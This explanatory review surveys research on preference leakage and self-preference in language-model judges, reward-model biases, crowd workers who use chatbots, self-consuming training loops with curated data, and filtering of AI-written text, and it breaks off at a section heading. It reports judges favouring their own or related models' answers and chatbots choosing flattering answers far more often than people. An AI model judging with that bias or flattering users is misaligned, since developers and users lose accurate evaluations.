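People cast most of the votes on Reddit, but developers also use preference labels from language models, which are cheaper. A model trained on these labels can learn the preferences of the model that produced them, even if people wrote both of the answers being compared.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges favored models trained on answers from the judge itself, from a descendant of the judge or from another model in its family. The effect was large when the evaluated models had been trained on such answers and much smaller when they had been trained only on labels.

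### How the experiment worked

OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each served as both teacher and judge. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate student on each set of answers. They used Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as students, in versions without chat training, because the chat versions might already have learned from one of the teachers.

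Two students then answered the same questions, 500 from Arena-Hard and 805 from the similar benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, and the judges picked the better answers. These are the AlpacaEval results for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge preferred its own student, although both judged the same answers. The preference leakage score measures this by comparing each student's win rate under its own teacher, W, with its average win rate under the two judges, W̄:

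$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_A-\bar W_A}{\bar W_A}+\frac{W_B-\bar W_B}{\bar W_B}\right)$$

GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95 percent across the two judges. GPT-4o itself gives the student 55.1 percent, which is 19.9 percent above that average. Gemini rates its own student 16.9 percent above the student's average. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4 percent. When the students are evenly matched, the score is close to the gap between the judges' win rates in percentage points, which is 18.3 here.

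The score therefore measures disagreement and cannot show which judge is wrong. It would be the same if GPT-4o were impartial and Gemini strongly biased, and it would be zero if both judges had the same bias. The next table averages the scores over the two benchmarks.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
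| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions, their choices also suggested that Gemini's judgments were the most biased toward its own students and Llama's were the least. The scores near zero may mean that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, not that both are unbiased.

### Descendants and families

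Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using only the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. To test descendants, they had each teacher's student write the training answers for a second student, which the original teacher judged. To test families, they replaced the judges with other models from the same companies.

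| Writer of the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, answering the same prompts as before | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family | 2.8% |

The results for descendants matter for the loop between models, since an intermediate model barely weakened the effect.

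With 1,305 questions, chance could easily move an average by two points, so small differences in the table mean little and the last score is hard to distinguish from zero. The judges for that row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are also older and presumably weaker. If they chose more randomly, their scores would be lower however closely they were related to the teachers.

The researchers also replaced part of the training answers with human-written ones. The score rose with the share of answers from the teacher, with no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared.

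### When the judge supplies only the labels

In the experiments so far, the students copied whole answers, but another experiment comes closer to isolating the judge's opinion. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written conversations. Each teacher then chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a student on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO adjusts a language model to favor the winning answers without a separate reward model.

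The leakage score was 5.2 percent, less than a quarter of the 23.6 percent for copied answers. One likely reason is that a label records only which answer won, while a full answer also shows the teacher's wording, layout and choice of points. The experiment covers one round of training, so it does not show whether repeated retraining on a judge's choices would strengthen the effect.

The judges did not seem to recognize their students' writing, since they were right at most 53 percent of the time when asked whether a student of theirs had written a text. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students wrote an answer was right 82 percent of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8 to 14.6 percent for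 Llama and Gemini.

Instructing a judge to be impartial did not reduce its bias. On pairs with human labels, the researchers measured how much more often the judge wrongly favored answers from models related to GPT-4 than wrongly rejected them. The difference was 17.8 points without the instruction and 18.3 with it. Correcting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

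### Self-preference and better answers

Preference leakage extends an older finding called self-preference, in which a model judge rates its own text above text that people consider equally good. An early demonstration was *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles, then chose between their own summaries and those of people or other models without being told who wrote each one.

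GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all tended to prefer their own summaries. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because Llama 2 reversed its choice 89 percent of the time when the order changed, and GPT-4 did so 25 percent. GPT-4 could also identify its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text better, their self-preference grew roughly in proportion.

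A judge can also be right to prefer its own answer, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for quality. Their evidence is that the rates at which two judges prefer their own summaries add up to more than 100 percent, so on some articles both judges must prefer their own. Like the leakage score, this total cannot show which judge is wrong.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they favored their own answers more strongly. For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments"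 that stand in for the answers' true quality.

Even a preference for a worse answer may have nothing to do with who wrote it. A judge that cannot solve a problem may simply guess which solution is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{judge picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's worse answer})$$

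They applied this test to four earlier sets of experiments, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. The table shows the results for one family of judges on AlpacaEval, where three other models decided which answer was worse.

| Judge | Picks its own worse answer | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
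| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judges pick other models' worse answers as often as their own, so their rates in the first column, the highest of any judges, are not evidence of self-preference. The largest judge seldom picks a worse answer, but it picks its own about twice as often as another model's. In this family, self-preference grows with size, which fits the finding of Chen and colleagues about stronger models. Chen and colleagues also found that long reasoning before a verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this.

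*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that model judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8 percent of this bias. The judges also favored answers from their own model family by about the same amount, a stronger family effect than in the leakage experiments.

### The PADMÉ results

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, found no consistent advantage for a judge's own output. They had three models act as customer-service agents and told them to behave better in one conversation than in another. 25 judges scored each conversation separately. A judge was correct if it gave the better conversation in a pair the higher score.

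The three agent models also served as judges. The last column, calculated from the averages in the paper, shows how much easier or harder each model's conversations were for all 25 judges.

| Judge | Accuracy on its own conversations | Accuracy on the others | Difference in points | Same difference, average of 25 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.5% | 77.4% | +9.1 | +7.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.3% | 68.9% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
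| Nemotron Lightning 3.5 | 52.1% | 67.8% | −15.7 | −7.6 |

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to the difficulty of the conversations. The average judge's results support this for the two gpt-oss models. About half of Nemotron's drop remains unexplained, but judges of similar accuracy also struggled with Nemotron's conversations. Mistral Large 2, which produced none of the conversations, scored 53 percent on Nemotron's and 70 and 72 percent on those of the gpt-oss models.

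But this is weak evidence against self-preference, because both conversations in a pair came from the same model. If a judge added a tenth of a point to every score for its own conversations, the order within each pair would usually stay the same, and so would the judge's accuracy. The experiment tests whether judges can distinguish good from bad in their own output, not whether they choose their own output over another model's.

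### Lists, length and jargon

Reward models can also favor features that many chatbots share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models and three chatbots with those of human raters.

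The reward models chose the structured version 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent of the time. People preferred the structured answers about as often as the reward models did, so the 89.5 percent figure is not evidence of an error. The reward models differed from people most on vague answers and jargon, where they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The chatbots chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about 50 percent of the time.

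Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the training data. All four reward models had been trained on Skywork, which combines several published preference datasets. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, an answer won 65.5 percent of the time when it was the only structured one in its pair, and 54.4 percent when it was the only one with jargon.

A modest preference in the labels can become a much stronger one in a reward model's choices. If structured answers win 65.5 percent of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula puts their reward score 0.64 above that of unstructured answers. A reward model that has learned this difference exactly will score the structured answer higher every time two answers differ only in structure. Training a language model to maximize the score then encourages it to use lists whenever possible, even though about a third of the labels favored the unstructured answer.

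To correct the reward models, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and trained the models further on the edited pairs. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average, while their RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. It also rose for structure, from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, because the new examples penalized a feature that people liked.

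### Human raters who use chatbots

A label can reflect a model's judgment even if a developer paid a person for it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked crowd workers to summarize research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up with other colleagues, they estimated the share at around 30 percent, and roughly halved it by asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to paste text. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34 percent of participants recruited through an online research platform said they had used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions.

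All three figures concern writing. Choosing between two answers takes only a click, so raters may have less reason to ask a chatbot, unless the answers are long or the developer wants a written explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid raters a dollar for a choice with a written justification. The quality controls they list are a limit of three judgments per person and a cap on simultaneous participants, which would not stop someone from asking a chatbot for both the choice and the justification.

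Majority votes only partly protect labels from raters who copy a chatbot's verdicts. Suppose 30 percent of raters copied the same chatbot. In a panel of three, at least two would do so about 22 percent of the time, and the chatbot's verdict would become the label regardless of the third vote. These raters would also agree with one another unusually often, so a developer who measured reliability by agreement might rate them above raters who judged for themselves.

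### From published labels to later models

Developers can pass on a model's labels without a web crawl by publishing them as a dataset that others download. UltraFeedback, which supplied the prompts for the leakage experiments, is a public collection of answers with ratings from a language model. Chang and colleagues also released their 1,000 pairs. They based the labels on their instructions to the agents, and two model judges checked them. Each pair cost 2.4 cents, including the conversations. In a sample checked by people, the majority agreed with 84.6 percent of the labels that passed both judges.

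Leaderboards also publish judgments made by models. According to Li and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard both use GPT-4 as the judge and both rank models trained on GPT output. Three of these models, all versions of Vicuna, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on a leaderboard based on human votes. With only three models, the difference could have causes other than preference leakage.

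It is less certain that labels made by models reach preference data through a web crawl. Large datasets are usually separate files, so a crawl may contain only a few examples from a dataset's description. A leaderboard page shows which model won but often not the answers. Reviews are a more plausible source because they combine a text with a verdict, and a developer could pair a favorably reviewed paper or product with a poorly reviewed one. If a model wrote the reviews, the pairs would reflect its judgment.

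| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Public datasets and leaderboards contain model-made judgments | Documented |
| Developers train reward models on combinations of public preference datasets | Documented for Skywork |
| A student trained on a judge's labels moves toward that judge's preferences | One experiment, with a small effect |
| Human raters pass on a chatbot's choice between two answers | Inferred from writing tasks |
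| Crawls capture enough model-made labels or reviews to affect mined preferences | Inferred |
| A label collected this way changes a later reward model | Inferred; none of these studies follows a label that far |

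## Retraining on selected outputs: what the selector does to later models

People's preferences can reach later models even when developers haven't deliberately collected preference labels. When chatbot users publish only the answers they like, training a new model on the published text passes on those preferences, even though the training data contain no votes or rejected answers.

The effect on later models depends on the person or program that selects the outputs. When readers with stable tastes select them, each generation of models produces more of what those readers like and less of everything else. A program that selects outputs by checking answers for errors can prevent model collapse, but its own mistakes limit how well it does so.

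### One pick out of K

The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each prompt, and users can enlarge the one they like. JourneyDB, a dataset for training image models, includes only the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when each generation of a model trains on outputs selected this way from the previous generation.

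In their analysis, the current model produces K outputs and a user picks one. Each output has a reward r, a number for how much users like it, and outputs with higher rewards are more likely to win:

$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The analysis assumes that the next model learns the distribution of the picks exactly, so the sampling errors behind the *Nature* experiment play no part. If K is very large, the probability p of an output x changes from generation t to the next as follows:

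$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\cdot\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ in generation } t}$$

Dividing by the average makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. If one output's reward is 0.69 higher than another's, its frequency relative to the other doubles in every generation, because e^0.69 is about 2. Smaller values of K weaken the effect, and no output can become more than K times as common in one generation.

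After t generations of this, an output's probability has grown in proportion to e to the power of t × r. Ferbach and colleagues point out that RLHF, with its usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, would give the same result if the penalty's weight were 1/t. Selection on the web can therefore act like preference training in which the penalty weakens with each generation, even though no developer has built a reward model or chosen the penalty.

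### Two styles over several generations

A small example shows how fast this can go. Suppose all outputs have either style A or style B, and users who see one of each pick A two-thirds of the time. Each user sees two outputs. If A's share is q, both outputs are A with probability q², and one of each appears with probability 2q(1 − q). A's share of the picks is therefore:

$$q_{\text{next}} = q^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2q(1-q)$$

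A's share rises from 50 percent to 58, 66 and 74 percent in the first three generations and reaches 98 percent after ten. With very large K, it would rise to 67, 80 and 89 percent in the first three generations.

Now suppose part of each generation's training data is reference data, meaning text of known human origin, and that people use both styles equally often. A's share still rises, but levels off below 100 percent.

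| Reference data in each generation | Where A's share settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 25% | 71% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 76% | 53% |

The last row is for training text that is 24 percent AI-written, in line with Visokay and colleagues' estimate for web pages. At that level, a two-to-one preference barely changes the mix of styles. The change becomes large only when selected model output makes up most of the data.

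However, the reference data must not pass through the same selection. If a developer's quality filter keeps human pages in style A twice as often as those in style B, the reference data will be two-thirds A. With 50 percent reference data, A's share then settles near 73 percent instead of 58.

In this example, half of all random pairs compare style A with style B at the start, but fewer than 5 percent do after ten generations without reference data. A developer who mined preferences from this material would have little evidence about how the two styles compare, and would be slow to notice if users began to prefer B.

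### Why reward rises while variety falls

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e to the reward rises in each generation by at least this amount:

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{variance of } e^{r}}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

In the example, this quantity can be 2 for style A and 1 for style B. Its average starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.08 to 1.58 in the first generation, slightly more than the guaranteed increase of 0.06.

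The variance in the formula links the two effects. Selection can raise the average reward only while some outputs have higher rewards than others. It does so by making lower-reward outputs rarer, which leaves smaller differences in reward for the next round of selection. The process ends when all remaining outputs have the same reward, the highest that the first model could reach.

In this limit, selection alone does not reduce variety among outputs that users like equally well. If users cared only about style, for instance, the mix of topics within style A would stay as it was in the first model, apart from losses due to finite samples. The later models also never produce anything that the first model could not. They produce its most popular outputs more reliably, so selection cannot replace new human text.

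Ferbach and colleagues prove that when real data are part of every generation, the average stays above its level in the real data and the model stays within a fixed distance of those data. The second guarantee requires the selected outputs to make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs users choose between. If selected outputs make up 24 percent and users choose between two, no output can become more than about 1.5 times as common as in the real data. With four outputs to choose from, the limit is 19 times, and with five the second guarantee no longer applies. These limits are loose, since A becomes only 1.05 times as common in the example with 76 percent reference data.

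### The image experiments

To test the theory, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, software standing in for the users picked 2,500 of them, and the generator trained on those. The rewards came from a classifier that estimated each image's class.

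In the first experiment, the reward was the classifier's estimate that an image showed an airplane. Within ten rounds, the output had collapsed to airplanes.

In the second experiment, an image scored well if the classifier was sure of its class, whichever class that was. The ten classes still became more and more unequal in size, because the classifier is surer about some than about others. Something similar could happen to text. Readers who consistently pick the clearest answer might unintentionally make topics rarer if they are hard to explain clearly.

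The third experiment repeated the second with two parts real images to one part selected images. The classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward rose and then leveled off, as the theory predicts.

Ferbach and colleagues also measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that look like real ones. It rose in all three experiments. Another measure, FID, which compares the whole collection of generated images with the real collection, got much worse in the two experiments without real data. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the unequal classes. A developer who judged the images one at a time would have seen an improvement and missed the collection's loss of variety.

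Each main graph shows one run, because 20 rounds took about 22 hours on one processor. Three separate runs of the confidence experiment gave similar results.

### When the selector checks correctness

Unlike matters of taste, many tasks have right answers, and on these selection can remove errors that would otherwise build up. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, first checked whether a model's output contains enough good answers for this to work. They trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, using 200,000 examples. They used beam search to produce up to 50 candidate answers per problem and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1 percent of the true values.

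| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single answer | 20.2% |
| The model's own favorite among 50 candidates | 19.2% |
| The best of the 50 candidates | 60.4% |

The model often produced a correct answer without ranking it first. A selector that could identify the correct answers would provide three times as many for training as one that took only the top-ranked answer.

Feng and colleagues then worked out how good the selector, which they call a verifier, has to be. Suppose a share p of the generated answers is wrong. The verifier keeps each correct answer with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. Correct answers are in the majority after selection if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means that p must be below this breakdown point:

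$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

| Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (no selection) | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

For example, if a generator is wrong 70 percent of the time, a verifier that keeps 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones raises the share of correct answers from 30 percent to about 63 percent.

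The theorem applies to questions with two possible answers. With unlimited training data, a new model becomes perfectly accurate if the error rate is below the breakdown point and learns the exact opposite of the truth if it is above. Real models would not change so abruptly, and Feng and colleagues describe perfect accuracy as an idealization.

The theorem's more questionable simplification is to describe the verifier with only two probabilities, as if its mistakes were random. A real verifier might accept the same false claim every time. Most of the selected answers on that topic could then be wrong, even if most of the selected data were correct overall.

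### The verifier's own errors as a limit

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how a verifier whose mistakes all point in one direction affects models over many generations. They used linear regression, as in the proof about accumulating data without selection, but trained each generation only on answers the verifier accepted.

The verifier has its own estimate of the correct weights, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge center. It accepts answers that are close enough to what those weights would predict. The accepted answers are therefore closer to the verifier's predictions, on average, than the full set of generated answers, and training on them moves the next model toward the knowledge center. With no new real data, the model eventually reaches it. A stricter verifier speeds this up but does not change where the model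 ends up.

A simplified version has only one number to learn. Suppose its true value is 10 and the verifier believes it is 9.

| First model's estimate | What happens over the generations | Error at the start | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Rises to 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 | Falls past 10 to 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 9.8 | Falls to 9 | 0.2 | 1 |

In the second row, the model improves until it reaches the true value, then gets worse as it continues toward the verifier's belief. In the third row, the model was already better than the verifier, so selection only makes it worse.

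Verification therefore helps most when the model starts out poor and the verifier is good. Yi and colleagues demonstrated this case by training an image model on only 500 handwritten digits, then retraining it 40 times on its own output. The digits degraded severely without a verifier, but with one they became sharp and looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

Chance can also mislead a selector. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a procedure in which a developer scores several changes to a language model and keeps the best one if it seems to be an improvement. Suppose every change lowers true performance by one point, but luck makes one of them look like an improvement in 30 percent of the rounds. Performance then falls by 0.3 points per round on average, even though every accepted change shows a measured gain. The developer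 is more likely to accept a harmful change when testing more candidates, and less likely when testing each on more questions. The proof assumes new test questions in every round, but developers usually reuse the same ones, which may make them more cautious about accepting later changes.

Forum votes can mislead in both ways, through luck when votes are few and through the steady advantage of posting first.

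### Tastes that follow the models

Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' tastes never change. Wei, Xie and colleagues drop this assumption in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026). In their analysis, each output has features, such as tone or topic, and users have preferences over them. After every round of training, these preferences move partway toward the average features of the new model's output.

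If users' tastes stay fixed, the style they like most comes to dominate the model's output, even if it starts out rare. The starting mix also matters when tastes shift. In an example that uses the paper's equations with invented numbers, style A begins with 80 percent of the output, but users prefer style B. After each round, their preferences move halfway toward what the model produces.

| Generation | A's share of the output | How often users pick A over B |
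|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 77% | 58% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 86% | 75% |

A's share falls at first, but users see so much of A that after one round they prefer it, and its share then rises toward 100 percent. If their tastes had stayed fixed, B would have taken over. Wei and colleagues call this effect "winner lock-in" and prove that any single output can become the only one if it starts with a large enough advantage and users' tastes are close enough to it.

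This kind of drift in standards is the hardest to detect. By the third generation, users sincerely prefer A, so a new survey would confirm that the model gives them what they want. Only a record of their earlier choices would show that they used to prefer B.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the model and its users settle into the same state wherever they began. Using the paper's bound on how strongly selection can magnify small differences between models, this guarantee would require selected outputs to make up less than about 17 percent of the training data even if users were almost indifferent, and less than 1 percent if they were moderately choosy. As with the other limits of this kind, much less reference data may be enough in practice.

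The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that tastes shift in this way. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that writing with a chatbot changes people's tone and vocabulary, that biased writing assistants can shift people's opinions, and that people who create with AI produce more uniform work. None of these findings shows that people who see more chatbot text come to prefer it, or how quickly they would. The outcome in the example depends on that speed. If users' preferences moved only a tenth of the way in each round, B would gain much more ground before their tastes changed.

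### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) makes a similar argument about beliefs. It defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and models people and AI systems that repeatedly update their beliefs on what the others believe. Whether this goes wrong depends on the number of agents, N, and on two numbers, λ₁ and λ₂, for how much people and AI trust each other. The critical point is:

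$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$$

The evidence for this threshold includes 15 simulations at each of three levels. At 0.9, the group's beliefs moved toward the truth. At 1.0, they still tended toward the truth, but the agents became overconfident. At 1.1, the group settled on a false value in every simulation.

One way to understand the threshold is that agents count the same evidence repeatedly. A person's belief influences the AI, which passes it to other people, and their beliefs then influence the AI again. If each cycle returns 90 percent of the previous cycle's influence, the total influence is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If each cycle returns 110 percent, the total grows without limit, and early errors can outweigh new evidence.

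This threshold is hard to apply to real chatbots. With a million users, trust levels of only about 0.001 in each direction would reach it. Either false beliefs lock in almost everywhere, which seems unlikely, or the trust between an AI and each user shrinks as the number of users grows. The second possibility is plausible because a developer who trains on a million people's text gives each person very little weight, but the simulations do not show how small that weight is.

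Using a single number for trust also treats beliefs that people can easily check, such as whether a recipe works, the same as beliefs they can't. Finally, the paper proposes detecting lock-in by a loss of diversity in a group's beliefs. But beliefs also become less diverse when people learn the truth, as they did in the simulations below the threshold, so this method would need an independent check on whether the shared belief is correct.

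### Several models and conflicting selectors

On the web, outputs that one model's users select can end up in another model's training data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that learn from each other's output. If both also train on enough real data, they settle into a stable state. But more selection by a model's own users does not always improve that model for them.

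The researchers trained two image generators on CIFAR-10. Software selected warm-colored images for one and cool-colored images for the other. In each round, half of the training data were real and half were selected outputs, some of which came from the other generator. They then added more selected images to the warm generator's training data, raising their share from 50 to 60 percent.

The additional selection made the warm generator's output warmer when at most 30 percent of the generated images it trained on came from the cool generator. When that share was larger, the output became less warm, which makes sense because the additional data then included more images that suited the opposite taste. In a setting where the two generators depended heavily on each other, neither did well by its own standard, and additional selection had little effect.

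Zhang and colleagues also argue that selection can backfire even when the selected data push the model in the right direction, because the second model may distort the change before passing it back. Their worked example of a text model and an image model is unconvincing because, with the numbers given, the two models would move further and further from the stable state instead of settling there. A separate simulation with bell curves supports a related claim, since more selection for one model lowered the other's reward when the two were closely linked.

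The language-model test in the same paper used two copies of a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-0.5B, one trained to summarize long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. In an extreme version of the loop, each copy trained only on data from the other's task, with no real data. Each copy's scores hardly changed on its own task's texts but improved on the other task's texts. The summarizer, for example, got better at summarizing short texts.

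Training had therefore changed both models, and the usual tests did not detect the change because they used a different kind of text. The same could happen to a developer whose training data include many forum answers written by another company's chatbot. If the developer tests the new model only on math and code, the results would not show a change in how it gives personal advice.

Some selectors may want a model to get worse. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, considered a company whose rival recruits people to pick outputs that ordinary users dislike. The model still improves for its users if these hostile choices mostly agree with users' genuine tastes. If they conflict, improvement is no longer certain, and adding real data is not a sufficient defense.

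### How much of this holds for language models

The evidence from language models is strongest for selection by correctness or quality. Besides their linear algebra task, Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries and trained new models on them. Models trained on unselected summaries did worse than the Llama 2 model that wrote them, even when trained on more summaries. Models trained on selected summaries could do better than the original, even though the selectors were imperfect.

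A stronger model was not always a better selector. Llama 3 gave worse results than Llama 2 when choosing among Llama 2's summaries. A selector has to separate a particular model's good outputs from its bad ones, and general ability does not guarantee that. A web crawl mixes the outputs of many models, so a filter that works well on one model's outputs may do poorly on another's.

Yi and colleagues report that repeatedly fine-tuning SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on news summaries also produced results that fit their theory, which predicts early gains that level off or reverse. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found a similar pattern in math when a model was repeatedly fine-tuned on its own solutions, filtered by a reward model. When every round used the same amount of data, performance improved and then declined. When the amount grew each round, performance mostly rose, and more smoothly, though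 some runs still declined after a great deal of training. Verification can therefore delay or prevent a decline, but these results do not support relying on one fixed filter indefinitely.

There is less evidence on selection by taste. Ferbach and colleagues tested no language model. Wei and colleagues report that their results on shifting tastes also hold for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a collection of news texts. The closest measurement of lost variety comes from Le's experiment with OPT-125m, where keeping the more probable half of each generation's text removed far more rare words than keeping a random half. But that experiment selected text by the model's own probability, which is at best a rough stand-in for the preferences of readers who like familiar text.

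A direct test would have real readers choose between a language model's answers, train the next model on their picks, and repeat this for several generations with different shares of human text in the training data. Each generation would need some readers who had not seen the earlier outputs, to separate the effect on the models from the effect on the readers.

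## Filtering by provenance: detectors, watermarks and labels

Readers and ranking software select text by its apparent quality. Developers can also select it by provenance, meaning who or what wrote it and when, and remove the output of older models before they train a new one. To find that output, they can run a detector, test for a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's text), or look for a label from the publisher.

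In small experiments, including human text in the training data reduced the damage from AI-generated text, and filtering with an imperfect detector prevented most of the rest. But no filter that examines only text can detect whether a model influenced the votes on it.

### Resampling with a detector

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested a way to filter text without knowing in advance which texts are human. They split the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-2, the dataset used in the *Nature* experiment, into passages of 512 tokens. They used two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, to generate a new second half for each passage. They then mixed these passages with human ones, retrained the original pretrained model on the mixture, and repeated the process for nine rounds.

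Their detector, a 150-million-parameter model called ModernBERT, had learned from human texts and the output of 27 language models. It gives each passage i a probability qᵢ that a model wrote it. The researchers then drew training passages at random, with these chances:

$$w_i = \frac{(1-q_i)^b}{\sum_j (1-q_j)^b}$$

The paper's formula gives a b of about 7.5, so a passage with a q of 10 percent is about 84 times as likely to enter the training data as one with a q of 50 percent. The researchers describe b as a correction for the detector's tendency to label too many texts as machine-written, but in practice it makes the selection stricter, because it reduces the chances of uncertain passages much more than those of clearly human ones. The researchers drew 1.5 times as many passages as the pool contained, using each at most ten times.

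The table shows perplexity on human-written test articles. From the second round on, the pool was one-third human text, one-third output from the latest model and one-third output from earlier ones.

| Model and sampling method | First model | After nine rounds, no filter | After nine rounds, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 50 most probable tokens | 29.2 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-2, all tokens | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
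| SmolLM2, 50 most probable tokens | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.6 |

Perplexity rose by 4 to 9 percent without the filter and by 1 to 2 percent with it. When the pool had no human text at all, GPT-2's perplexity rose to 48 with the first sampling method and 59 with the second. Keeping human text in the pool therefore did most of the work, and the detector prevented most of the damage that remained. (With beam search, the method in the *Nature* experiment, perplexity reached 78, which suggests that beam search made that collapse worse.)

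Drayson and colleagues say that a model has collapsed if it performs worse with generated text added than a model trained on the human text alone. When half of the pool was human, the resampled models did better than models trained on only the human half. Extra training could explain this. Counting repeats, the resampled models trained on three times as many passages as the human half contained, and the paper does not mention repeating the human text for the comparison models.

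Resampling had a mixed effect on the models' own writing. For SmolLM2 at temperature 0.9, it made the output 11 to 20 percent more diverse. But in two of the three mixtures, it lowered the score for similarity to human writing by 10 to 13 percent.

The detector's task was also easier than it would be on the web. Without a filter, the generated text became less like human writing in later rounds and so easier to detect, whereas text from newer chatbots does not degrade in this way. When Drayson and colleagues tested the detector on unfamiliar types of text and on GPT-4, whose output it had not been trained on, its accuracy fell from 94.8 to 86.1 percent.

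### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

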